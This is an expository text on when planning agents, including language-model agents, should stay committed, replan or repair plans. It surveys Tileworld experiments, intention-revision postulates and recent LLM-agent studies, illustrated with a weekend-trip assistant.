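Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, got clearer results from a simpler game. They removed the tiles, so the agent only had to reach a hole before it vanished. The agent always knew where everything was without having to look. Kinny and Georgeff measured its effectiveness as its score divided by the total it could have earned, and ran five games for each data point.

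They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned every four steps, and a bold one that replanned only when it had finished its plan. They also varied how fast the environment changed and how long planning took.

When planning took four units of time, the bold agent did best. Replanning before every step more than triples the time it takes to reach a hole, as in the earlier ten-step example, and the hole may vanish in the meantime. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, the cautious agent did as well as the bold one.

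The bold agent had an obvious handicap in this comparison, because it kept walking towards its hole even after the hole had vanished. If a hole disappears five steps into a twelve-step route, the agent wastes the other seven. Kinny and Georgeff therefore tried letting the bold agent interrupt its plan for particular events:

| When the bold agent interrupts its plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Best when planning is slow, but the cautious agent catches up when planning is quick and the world changes fast |
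| Its target vanishes | Beats the cautious agent at every rate of change |
| Its target vanishes or a nearer hole appears | Better still |
| Any new hole appears | Usually worse than never interrupting |

The last two rows show how much the choice of trigger matters. A nearer hole is often a better target, and the agent can recognize one by comparing two distances. Most new holes aren't better targets, but they take just as long to plan for. If a new hole appears every eight time units and planning takes four, an agent that replans for every new hole spends half its time planning.

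### A larger replication

Five games per data point is a small sample, but Pollack reported a much larger experiment in 1994, using a harder version of the Tileworld. The agent had to maintain its fuel supply, and it could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes. It earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It could carry several tiles at once, but this burned fuel faster.

The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 games for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each game lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it noticed.

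The most committed agent had the higher average score at all 11 rates of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. These are some of the results:

| Rate of change | t statistic for the advantage of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

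The t statistic compares the difference between the two averages with how much scores vary from game to game, so a high value doesn't by itself mean a large difference. But Pollack found that the difference also rose to a peak and then fell. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring them saves little time. As the world speeds up, each deliberation uses time the agent needs for acting. In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so ignoring a good one matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at almost everything, so their scores could differ only slightly.

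Making the agent more committed also had diminishing returns, and past a certain point it stopped improving the score. Extra caution didn't lower the score of an agent that was already cautious.

### Whether caution wins in a fast world

A common summary of this research is that bold agents do best in slow worlds and cautious agents do best in fast ones. Schut and Wooldridge express a similar intuition, that an agent should drop its plan quickly if the world changes often, and one of their results seems to support it. They used a 20 × 20 grid without tiles, set planning time at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80.

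But their bold agent never replanned mid-plan, so it had the same handicap as Kinny and Georgeff's first version. Planning that takes no time also removes the main disadvantage of caution. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most because it replanned after every move. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that caution can win in a fast world if planning takes little or no time and the bold agent doesn't react when its target disappears. An agent that stays committed but watches its target does better than one that constantly replans.

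Schut and Wooldridge were mainly testing their adaptive agent, which uses the rule described earlier to estimate when deliberation is worthwhile. When planning took no time, it beat both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. That is an advantage if moving uses fuel, though the agent may have moved less partly because it spent more time planning.

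The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster and, more surprisingly, as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen while the agent plans, so the agent does better to replan sooner. Their rule may exaggerate this effect, because it leaves out the time that deliberation takes.

The agent in this experiment also had the true rate at which holes appear, and it wasn't compared with a bold agent that monitors its target. So the experiment doesn't show that estimating the value of deliberation is better than replanning when a few well-chosen events occur.

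### Planning frequency in language-model agents

Robot designers generally expect frequent replanning to make a robot more reliable. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) says it is unclear whether this holds when a language model does the planning, because the model can make mistakes each time it replans.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should replan. They told Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan every k steps and to choose only an action at the steps in between. They tried several values of k, as well as an agent that never wrote a plan. They ran each agent 100 times in each of two environments. One was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The other was a graph search in which the agent sees only nearby nodes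 and has to find a path to a target.

In both, the agents that planned at moderate intervals did best. In Crafter, the results included these (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model generates):

| When the agent plans | Average reward | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the benefit. Compared with never planning, the best interval improved the reward by only about a tenth and used about twenty times as many tokens. A designer who pays per token might reasonably decide not to have this model plan at all.

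The result resembles the old one, but the cause is different. The cautious Tileworld agent lost because the world moved on while it planned. Crafter and the graph search wait for the agent, so planning takes no time in the game. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to instability. In their framework, the cost of planning is the sum of three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

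C_tokens is the cost of generating the text, C_latency is the cost of the delay (zero here), and C_noise is the harm done by changing plans too often. They model the last as:

C_noise = k_noise × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise is a constant. They use this formula to explain the trade-off and don't calculate it from data. They did measure how often each agent in the graph search went back to the node it had been at two moves earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, which suggests it kept changing its plan. The agent that never planned also did so often.

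Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld agent always finds a shortest route to its target, so if nothing has changed, planning again produces a route that is just as good. A language model may write a different plan each time, and switching plans halfway may produce a sequence of steps that doesn't achieve the goal. Designers of language model agents therefore have another reason to make plans stable, because sticking to a plan protects the agent from errors in its own planning as well as saving effort.

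If the formula is right, better planners should lose less to instability, and raising Q from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the loss by four-fifths. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, so the best interval for a model from late 2026 could be quite different.

The pattern varied even among the models Paglieri and colleagues tested. A smaller Llama model did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much worse there when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for private reasoning. In the graph search, Gemini did best when it didn't plan or when it planned every 16 steps, which almost always meant planning only once. Paglieri and colleagues suggest the search was too easy for Gemini to need more planning.

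*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its agent, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, followed instructions in a simulated world called BabyAI and updated its plan every one, two or five steps. Updating at every step worked best, and the success rate was 14.96% lower with updates every five steps. The agent also took longer routes with the five-step interval, averaging 24.5 steps compared with 18.2 for the two-step interval. However, it had learned in training to update its plan at every step, so the longer intervals were unfamiliar to it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use frequent updates well, but agents trained differently may not benefit from them.

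### Letting the agent choose when to plan

Planning at fixed intervals is a crude rule for a language model too. Paglieri and colleagues first tried telling the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well in Crafter.

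The trained model earned an average reward of 0.387, slightly above the best result for the model almost nine times its size, and generated 85% fewer tokens. Training accounts for some of this, so a fairer comparison is with a model of the same size trained the same way on the same actions, but with the plans removed, which earned 0.298. Reinforcement learning didn't work without the example games. Trained that way, a model that could choose when to plan earned 0.210, less than the 0.274 earned by one that never planned.

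Paglieri and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the plans. By its count, the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 16% and 35%. The trained agent was therefore better at deciding when to replan, though about 39% of its plans were still neither completed within 15 steps nor replaced for a good reason.

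Robot researchers have tried triggers closer to those of Kinny and Georgeff. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two ways of supervising a robot-control model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In the first, a separate vision-language model checks on the robot every five steps. In the second, the system calls for a new plan only when signals about the robot's progress indicate a problem. Across three control models, the first method averaged between 57 and 110 calls per episode, and the second between 0.2 and 2.

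With the weakest of the three, OpenVLA, the system replanned in 40.8% of episodes, and 47.1% of those ended in success. So about 19% of all episodes included a replan and then succeeded, although some might have succeeded without replanning. The comparison covers the number of calls, not success rates, so constant checking might still catch problems that the progress signals miss.

### When the world doesn't wait

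*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds the time pressure that Crafter leaves out. In its games, the world moves forward one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the game uses a default action, which in Snake is to keep going in the same direction.

Their version of Snake is a close relative of the Tileworld, because food appears and then vanishes. They tested three designs. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to work out a sequence of moves, which could take several steps of the game. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers more briefly, to choose one move at every step. The third design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once and let the reactive one read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Each score below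 is an average of 32 runs, on a scale where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved:

| Tokens per step of the game | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (slowest) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 8,000 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 (fastest) | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The planning agent's score collapsed because the agent acted on old information. In one game, the snake moved forward while the model was thinking, and the agent then followed its finished plan and steered the snake into a wall. The reactive agent's score didn't change because it always finished thinking within 4,000 tokens. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the planning agent's score also fell on a harder version of Snake, from 0.74 to 0.01.

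The experiment doesn't isolate how often an agent should reconsider, because the reactive agent both decides afresh at every step and thinks much faster. Its win in the fast world is therefore not clear support for the common summary. The experiment reproduces the conditions under which Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent caught up, namely quick planning, fast change and a rival that ignores what happens during its plan. Stale plans are also more dangerous in Snake, where a collision ends the game, than in the Tileworld, where walking to an empty square only wastes time.

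AgileThinker is closer to the bold agent that watches its target, because it keeps a long-term plan while a faster process responds to events. It beat the planning agent at every speed but the slowest. At the fastest speed in Snake, it scored less than the reactive agent alone, although Wen and colleagues describe its advantage over the planning-only and reactive-only agents as consistent. The planner may have been too far behind at that speed for its output to help.

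DeepSeek's own service took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens, so even the fastest game allowed about three minutes per move. Most of the assistant's decisions about New York can wait that long, but a discounted hotel room might be gone by then. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) tries to prepare agents for time pressure by training them on slow versions of Snake and Frogger and then gradually speeding up the games.

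### From the grid to the weekend

In the Tileworld, the researcher sets the planning time, so the agent's designer can work out how often it should plan. But a language model may think for a few seconds about one problem and several minutes about the next. Setting a limit doesn't fully solve this. Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its thinking budget, and that DeepSeek-R1 usually failed to produce a useful action when they cut it off at the limit. An assistant could estimate its thinking time from how long it has taken before, but the estimate will sometimes be badly wrong.

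The success of the bold agent that watches its target also depends on perfect sensing. Kinny and Georgeff's agent learned immediately and without effort that its hole had vanished, but the New York assistant has to visit the theatre's website to find out whether the show is still on. The language-model agents described earlier seldom looked at the state of their world. If an assistant replans only when it notices a cancellation but never checks for one, it won't do much better than an assistant that ignores cancellations. The designer therefore has to choose how often the assistant checks as well as how often it reconsiders, and the assistant can check much more often than it deliberates.

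Finally, the agents in the simplified Tileworld pursue one hole at a time, and an agent that changes its target loses only the steps it has already taken. If the assistant switches to Washington on Thursday, it loses $495 on the hotel, so it has more reason to stay committed than the grid experiments suggest. The weekend plan also has parts that can change separately. If the train is cancelled, the assistant can look for a coach and keep the hotel booking and the theatre ticket, whereas a Tileworld agent that replans computes a new route.

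## Changing a plan while keeping what still holds

Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant reopens the plan for Saturday night, and the user chooses the Washington concert. The assistant has already bought her a train ticket for $275 and a theatre ticket for $198, booked a hotel room for $495, and asked a neighbour to feed her cat from Friday to Sunday. If it deleted the whole plan and started again, it would lose track of the bookings and ask the neighbour twice. If it only replaced the musical with the concert, her hotel room would still be in New York.

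### From the musical to the concert

A better procedure is to:

1. find what changed;
2. trace what depended on it;
3. drop the intentions whose purpose is gone;
4. keep the rest;
5. fill the gaps;
6. undo, or make up for, completed acts that no longer serve a purpose.

Here a single intention changed, the one to see the musical. The assistant can trace what depended on it by following the causal links and purposes stored with the plan:

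| Part of the plan | Its purpose | What the assistant does now |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre ticket | To see the musical | Resells it |
| Train to New York | To get to the theatre | Exchanges it for a train to Washington |
| Hotel in New York | To sleep near the theatre | Cancels it and books one in Washington |
| Neighbour feeds the cat | The user is away | Keeps the arrangement |
| Cancel the theatre-club membership | The user no longer wants it | Keeps the intention |

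The assistant also has to buy a concert ticket, and it should do this before it sells the theatre ticket, in case the concert sells out. For an hour or so, the user will own tickets to two shows on the same night, but her plans are still consistent because she intends to go to only one.

If the user is also meeting her friend in Brooklyn on Sunday, she still has a reason to go to New York, so the assistant should work out whether she can do both before it exchanges the train ticket.

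The assistant needs new intentions for the clean-up, as it does when it aborts a task. One is to cancel the hotel room by Wednesday, when free cancellation ends. Cancelling in time undoes the booking completely, but reselling the theatre ticket for $150 still leaves a loss of $48.

This clean-up can also limit when the assistant can carry out the steps it keeps. If the theatre lets only members resell tickets, the assistant has to sell the ticket before it cancels the membership.

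### Revising beliefs

Most formal work on revising intentions starts from the logic of belief revision. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions that any rational change of beliefs should meet, now known as the AGM postulates. van Zee and colleagues use an equivalent version by Katsuno and Mendelzon. Let ψ stand for everything the agent believes, φ for the new information, and ψ ∘ φ for what the agent believes afterwards:

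- **R1:** The agent believes φ afterwards.
- **R2:** If φ is consistent with ψ, the agent simply adds φ and gives up nothing.
- **R3:** If φ is consistent in itself, so is the result.
- **R4:** Only the content of ψ and φ matters, not the wording.
- **R5 and R6:** Learning two things together has the same result as learning one and then adding the other, as long as the second is consistent with what the agent believes after the first.

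Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks possible situations by plausibility and, on learning φ, believes whatever holds in the most plausible situations where φ is true. Suppose the assistant believes that the Friday train and the Friday coach are both running, then learns that one of them isn't, but not which. It might rank the situations like this, from most to least plausible:

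1. Both are running.
2. Only the coach is running.
3. Only the train is running.
4. Neither is running.

The news rules out the top-ranked situation, so the assistant moves to the next one in the ranking. It stops believing that the train is running but still believes that the coach is. With a different ranking, it would have dropped its belief about the coach instead. The postulates allow either ranking, since they limit how an agent revises its beliefs but don't specify which ranking it uses.

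### Revising intentions

In 2010, Icard, Pacuit and Shoham extended these ideas to the database of beliefs and intentions that Shoham had proposed. As Leask summarizes their model, the database must be consistent and coherent after every revision, even if the agent has to abandon existing intentions. van Zee and colleagues developed this into a revision in two steps, where I is the agent's set of intentions and i is a new one:

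(ψ, I) ∗ (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ φ, I) ⊗ i

The agent first revises its strong beliefs, those that don't depend on what it intends, using R1 to R6. It then fits the new intention in with the old ones, in light of its revised beliefs. This second step, written ⊗, produces a new set of intentions I′ that must meet five conditions:

- **P1:** I′ is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
- **P2:** If i alone is coherent with those beliefs, I′ includes i, even if every older intention has to go.
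- **P3:** If i fits alongside all the older intentions, the agent adds it and drops nothing.
- **P4:** I′ contains nothing except older intentions and i.
- **P5:** The agent drops no more than it has to, so putting back anything it dropped would make I′ incoherent.

When the user chooses the concert, P2 adds it to the plan and P1 removes the musical, because she can't attend both. If the concert had already sold out, P1 would have kept it out of the plan, and P5 would have kept the musical in.

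New information can therefore remove an intention, but a new intention can't change a strong belief. If the assistant learns that the concert has sold out, it has to drop the concert. But the user's choice of the concert isn't evidence that tickets are left. Treating it as evidence would be what van Zee and colleagues call wishful thinking.

A new intention changes the agent's weak beliefs, and dropping it can require a chain of further changes. If the assistant drops the concert, it must also drop its expectation that the user will be in Washington, then the restaurant it chose there, then anything that depended on the restaurant. A program that keeps "the user will be in Washington" in the same list as "the hotel has confirmed the room" will have trouble doing this, because the list doesn't mark which entries depend on the program's own decisions.

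A strong belief that the agent will never rob a bank would rule out the robbery described earlier. But van Zee and colleagues warn that a later revision could remove that belief. If an agent must never do something, they recommend leaving that action out of its options.

### What the postulates don't cover

P5 can require the assistant to keep the Friday train to New York in the plan, even though the user no longer has any reason to go there. She could take the train, sleep at the hotel and travel to Washington on Saturday in time for the concert, so the train is coherent with the concert. The logic represents an intention as an action and a time, without a purpose, so it cannot identify intentions that have become pointless.

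P4 prevents the agent from adding anything except the new intention, so a planner has to find the train to Washington separately. P4 also means that a false report can remove an intention that a later correction doesn't restore. Suppose a newspaper reports that the theatre has cancelled the musical, then corrects itself an hour later. Van Zee and colleagues use Darwiche and Pearl's conditions for repeated belief revision, and under one of them, the correction restores the beliefs the assistant would have had without the first report. But the assistant has already dropped the musical, and none of the postulates restores it. It would do better to suspend the intention after a single report and delete it only after checking with the theatre.

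The revised plan can also depend on whether an agent handles changes together or one at a time. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also decides to go to the movies at the time it had set aside for the meal. If it handles both changes together, it keeps the dentist appointment and replaces the meal with the movie. If it handles the new belief first, it has to drop either the dentist or the meal, and if it drops the dentist, the movie then replaces the meal and the agent misses an appointment it could have kept. An assistant should therefore read a user's whole message before it cancels anything.

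When there are several ways to restore coherence, P5 doesn't pick the best. Suppose the assistant learns that a work trip will last longer than expected, so the user can either go on the trip or keep both a concert and a dinner. P5 allows either choice, but *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) proposes a stricter standard. As Leask explains, a strongly rational agent's intentions must bring at least as much benefit as any consistent alternative, where benefit is the value of the desires they satisfy minus the cost of the intended actions. If the trip is worth 100 and costs 30, its benefit is 70. If the concert and dinner are worth 100 together and cost 20, their benefit is 80, so the user should skip the trip.

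Leask objects that theories like these usually take too much computation and are hard to turn into working agents. Leask shows that GROVE, which compares whole sequences of steps, meets the weaker of Grant and colleagues' two standards. That standard requires consistency but not the greatest benefit. The comparison counts the agent's progress so far, but that progress doesn't settle the choice. A rover on its way to one rock should still abandon it if it prefers another and can't collect both.

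Checking only a sample of the possible sequences, as GROVE's bounded version does, can work even when there are very many of them. If 1% of the sequences are good enough, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one good one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether there are thousands of sequences or hundreds of millions. The chance is lower if good sequences are much rarer.

### Keep, patch or discard

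An agent that changes its plan also has to decide what to do with the information it has gathered. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this for language-model agents that have already made tool calls when the user changes the request. The agent can keep each stored result, patch it with little extra work, or discard it.

In Chowdhury's example, an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. What it should do next depends on what the user says:

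| The user's message | What changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Also check the reviews" | A new requirement | Keep all three results and add a step |
| "Never mind the fancy options" | One requirement fewer | Drop the rating filter and patch the next step, a ranking, to cover more hotels |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | A different location | Discard the location filter's result and everything after it |

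The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The user didn't mention ratings, so a judge looking only at the rating filter would keep its result, even though that result lists well-rated hotels in the wrong place.

An agent should record the provenance of each step and result, meaning the requirements it used to choose the step or compute the result. Each step or result also depends on the requirements behind any earlier results it used. When a requirement changes, a program can follow these records forward and mark everything affected.

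Chowdhury adapts the AGM postulates for belief revision to plan revision. Under the adapted postulates, the new plan must satisfy the revised request, contain no contradictions, reuse nothing that is out of date, keep results the change doesn't affect, and have the lowest possible cost.

### Why judging one step at a time fails

Chowdhury proves that a judge that sees only one step can't both avoid reusing stale results and always find the cheapest plan. The proof uses two cases that look identical from that step. Suppose the step ranks a list of hotels by rating, and the user then changes the location:

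- If the list came from a search that ignored location, the ranking is still valid, and the agent can filter it by location afterwards. It should keep the ranking.
- If the list came from a search by location, the ranking covers the wrong hotels. The agent should discard it.

In both cases, the judge's input is a step that depends on ratings and a change that doesn't involve them. If the judge is deterministic, it gives the same answer both times. If that answer is "keep", the agent reuses a stale result in the second case. If it is anything else, the agent repeats the step in the first case even though the earlier result was still good.

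The theorem doesn't cover a judge that answers at random, but a judge that kept the ranking half the time would still be wrong half the time in each case. A better language model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the judge lacks the information it needs. Chowdhury shows that it is enough to tell the judge whether the results feeding into the step are still valid, provided the judge uses this information correctly and an exact planner completes the plan.

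In Chowdhury's preferred design, a language model only identifies what kind of change the user has made. An ordinary program then uses the provenance records to work out the consequences, so the model doesn't have to judge each step separately.

### How well classifying the change works

Chowdhury tested both designs on 1,080 cases built from CostBench, a benchmark of travel-planning tasks. In each case, the user changed a request early, midway or late in the task. Savings are a share of the most that any correct method could have saved compared with starting again:

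| Method | Correct results | Share of possible savings |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100% | 0% |
| Reuse everything | 67% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o classifies the change once | 100% | 90% to 100% |

The single classification recovered all the possible savings when the changes followed a template and 90% when they were paraphrased. All its mistakes involved the message "that's more than I need", which GPT-4o classified as a change of preference. These mistakes made the agent redo work but did not lead to wrong answers. With perfect labels, the average cost was 43% lower than the cost of starting again.

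The step-by-step judge reused no stale results here and lost savings only by discarding too much. The dangerous failure that the theorem allows, reusing stale results, did occur on a set of artificial tasks designed so that some results would become stale only because of earlier ones. GPT-4o reused 30 stale results when it judged each step alone. When Chowdhury told it which earlier results were still valid, it reused only two but recovered just 52% of the possible savings. By then it had enough information but still reasoned poorly about it. With the same extra information, GPT-4o-mini went from reusing no stale results to reusing 17. Classifying the change once recovered all the savings, with no stale results, for both models and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

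Judging each step separately sometimes works well. On a third benchmark, STT-Arena, where each task is a checklist of conditions to meet, GPT-4o recovered 98.5% of the savings this way and reused one stale result in 150 cases. This may be because changing one item on a checklist seldom affects the others.

The single question was also quite easy on CostBench, where the model had to decide whether the user had changed what she wanted or only how far the agent should take the task. The designer had already supplied the dependencies and the rule for following them. The results are good evidence for having a program follow the dependencies, but they don't show that a model could classify every change a real user might make.

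In a separate test with GPT-5 on 120 STT-Arena tasks, the agent kept the work it had done. When it also kept the full conversation, it passed 11% of the tasks, no better than when it started over. When Chowdhury replaced the conversation with a summary of what was done and what remained, it passed 52%. On the 12 tasks where both runs passed, the run with the summary used 41% fewer tool calls. So keeping valid results isn't enough if the agent must find them among old messages about a request the user has dropped. The assistant would probably do better with the note "cat arranged, New York hotel cancelled, Washington hotel needed" than with three weeks of messages about a musical.

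Chowdhury is the paper's only author, the judges were three models from two companies, and none of the changes came from real users. GPT-4o was already dated when the paper appeared in September 2026. Newer models might judge single steps much better, which wouldn't affect the theorem but could reduce the other design's practical advantage.

The method also assumes that the agent has recorded everything each result depends on. If a dependency may be missing, Chowdhury suggests treating the result as dependent on everything, which is safe but wasteful. The method also requires that discarding a result have no further consequences, which is true of a list of hotels but not of a hotel booking. It could identify which searches to repeat, but the assistant would still need to arrange the refunds.

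### Repairing a plan or making a new one

If the railway cancels the Friday train, the assistant can repair its plan by replacing the train with a coach, or it can replan, which means computing a new plan from the current state. In the worst case, repair is no easier than replanning, even though most of the work is already done.

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) mathematically compares the difficulty of modifying an old plan with that of planning from scratch. If the old plan is empty, the two tasks are the same, so modification can't be easier in general. Requiring the new problem to resemble the old one doesn't change this. An agent could start with no goals and an empty plan, then add one goal at a time and modify the plan after each. If every small modification were easy, planning for all the goals would be easy too.

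Repair can be harder than replanning if the agent has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it has to search for the largest set of old steps it can keep as well as for a plan that works. Nebel and Koehler ask whether, given an old plan, a new problem and a number k, there is a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least k of the old steps. They found kinds of problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently from scratch, but for which this question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. This holds even when the old and new goals differ by a single condition.

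Keeping the most steps may also produce a plan nobody wants. When the user switches to the concert, the plan that keeps the most old steps might send her to Washington by way of New York, as P5 did. Nebel and Koehler recommend this conservative repair only when keeping as many steps as possible is crucial, such as when an agent has to change a plan it is already carrying out. Otherwise, they regard the old plan as a source of pieces to reuse where that helps. They also stress that worst-case results don't rule out savings in practice.

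*Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), compared repair with replanning, both for surprises in the world and for changes of goal. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, by Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), these experiments showed that repair could produce new plans faster and with fewer changes. Fox and colleagues call the similarity between the new plan and the old one "stability". Bratman's use of the word is about how readily an agent reopens a plan. An agent that reconsidered constantly but changed very little each time would be stable in the first sense but not in Bratman's.

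A simple way to measure the difference between two plans is to count the steps removed and the steps added. If the assistant replaces the train with a coach, it removes two steps (buying the train ticket and taking the train) and adds two, so the difference is 4. If it also changes hotels, it replaces the booking and the check-in, and the difference is 8. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents what it claims is the first method guaranteed to find a plan as close as possible to the old one. Nebel and Koehler's results suggest that meeting this guarantee will sometimes take a lot of computation.

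But the count gives every step the same weight. Changing a hotel that the user can no longer cancel would lose $495, and changing one that the assistant hasn't booked yet would lose nothing, but both changes add 4 to the difference. A designer could weight each change by the money it would lose and the trouble it would cause other people.

### Three ways to repair a hierarchy

Repair techniques also differ in which new plans they allow. Zaidins and colleagues compared three programs that repair hierarchical plans. Suppose the method "go by train" has the steps "go to the station", "buy a ticket" and "board", and the railway cancels the train after the user has completed the first two.

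REWRITE looks for a complete new plan that begins with exactly the steps already taken, with no limit on how much the rest can change. It would fail here because no single method for getting to New York starts with buying a train ticket and ends with boarding a coach. The other two programs, SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER, can start the task again with a different method. They leave the wasted steps in the record and send the user to the coach station.

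Both programs try to change as little of the hierarchy as they can, but they look for problems differently. SHOPFIXER follows causal links to find the first task whose preconditions no longer hold. IPYHOPPER replans the failed task, simulates the rest of the plan, and repairs the next failure it finds, repeating this until the plan works or no options remain.

SHOPFIXER also checks the conditions for using a method, while IPYHOPPER checks only whether each action is possible. Suppose the assistant's method "stay near the theatre" applies only if the user is seeing a show. If the theatre cancels the show, the assistant can still book the room, so IPYHOPPER would accept that part of the plan. SHOPFIXER would detect that the method no longer applies. If the designer writes such conditions into the methods, they can therefore partly replace recorded purposes.

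Zaidins and colleagues ran the programs on three standard sets of planning problems. REWRITE was often the slowest because it recomputes so much of the plan. IPYHOPPER could be faster on small problems because its simple approach needs little preparation. SHOPFIXER's causal links helped more on larger problems. The researchers had helped develop SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER, but they wrote their own version of REWRITE because no working one was available. A version by REWRITE's inventors, or one using a different planner, might have been faster.

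All three programs respond to surprises in the world, such as a cancelled train. When the user replaces the musical with the concert, the task at the top of the hierarchy changes, and most of the tasks below it are dropped too.

For this reason, the assistant should usually replan when the main goal changes, and repair when a change affects only a small part of the plan. It has more reason to repair if it has already paid for the other parts or if other people are relying on them. If the railway cancels the train on Thursday, when the hotel is no longer refundable, the assistant should look for a coach and keep the rest of the plan. If the railway cancels three weeks ahead, before the assistant has booked anything, the assistant might as well plan the weekend again, since a different hotel might suit a coach passenger better.

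The choice matters less if the replanner has an accurate description of the current state. If the description includes a hotel room in New York that is already paid for, a planner looking for the cheapest weekend will use that room even if it isn't told to preserve the old plan. But it won't take into account a promise to meet a friend outside the theatre unless the designer penalizes plans that break promises.

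### When the user interrupts

Users often change their minds while an agent is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests agents on long website tasks that users interrupt partway through, for example to correct a mistake or revise a goal. The benchmark covers three kinds of interruption scenario and five kinds of website, and the researchers used it to test six language models. Because the agents' clicks and typing change the websites, an interrupted agent has to continue with the websites as it left them. If it has put a New York hotel room in the shopping basket and the user then asks for Washington instead, the New York room will still be in the basket.

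Chowdhury points out that benchmarks of this kind, including InterruptBench, measure whether an agent eventually adapts to the change but not how much valid work it reuses. An agent that starts again after every message could do well on such a test and still be slow and expensive. A fuller test would also check for leftovers from the old plan, such as a hotel booking the agent never cancelled.

In one of Chowdhury's CostBench experiments, the user changed the request four times. An agent with perfect labels gave the right result every time, at 58% of the total cost of starting again after each change. An agent that reused everything failed at the first change that replaced a requirement, and never recovered.

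Chowdhury's method doesn't cover changes that arrive while a tool call is still running. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) deals with a related problem in chat programs that schedule messages. In one example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the program schedules a good-luck message for that morning. She then says the interview is cancelled. Unless the program checks the message again before sending it, she will still get it.

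In Yang's design, the program can keep, postpone, replace or cancel each pending message separately. When a message is due, the program reconsiders it against the latest information before sending it. For follow-ups further ahead, it stores a time to decide what to say and doesn't write the message until then. If the user sends something new while the program is still planning, it checks whether the plan relies on outdated information before adopting it.

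The New York assistant could use the same checks for more than messages. When the user chose the concert, the assistant may have already set a reminder for six o'clock on Saturday that her show starts at eight, and may have been partway through sending the theatre a request for an aisle seat. Neither is a booking, so an assistant that checked only its bookings would miss both.

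## Keeping to a plan when later preferences oppose it

The user dropped the musical because of news that the singer had announced a concert. An agent can also want to abandon a plan without learning anything relevant. Someone who decides on Friday night to go running at six the next morning already knows that the bed will be warm, but at six she still wants to stay in it. Tests for cancelled trains and attractive new options don't help her, because neither has come up.

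### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a travel site owes the user a refund. The assistant can collect $50 on day 5 or wait and collect $100 on day 8. It values delayed money by this formula:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

| Day | Value of $50 on day 5 | Value of $100 on day 8 | The assistant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 6 = 8.3 | 100 / 9 = 11.1 | $100 |
| 3 | 50 / 3 = 16.7 | 100 / 6 = 16.7 | Neither |
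| 4 | 50 / 2 = 25 | 100 / 5 = 20 | $50 |
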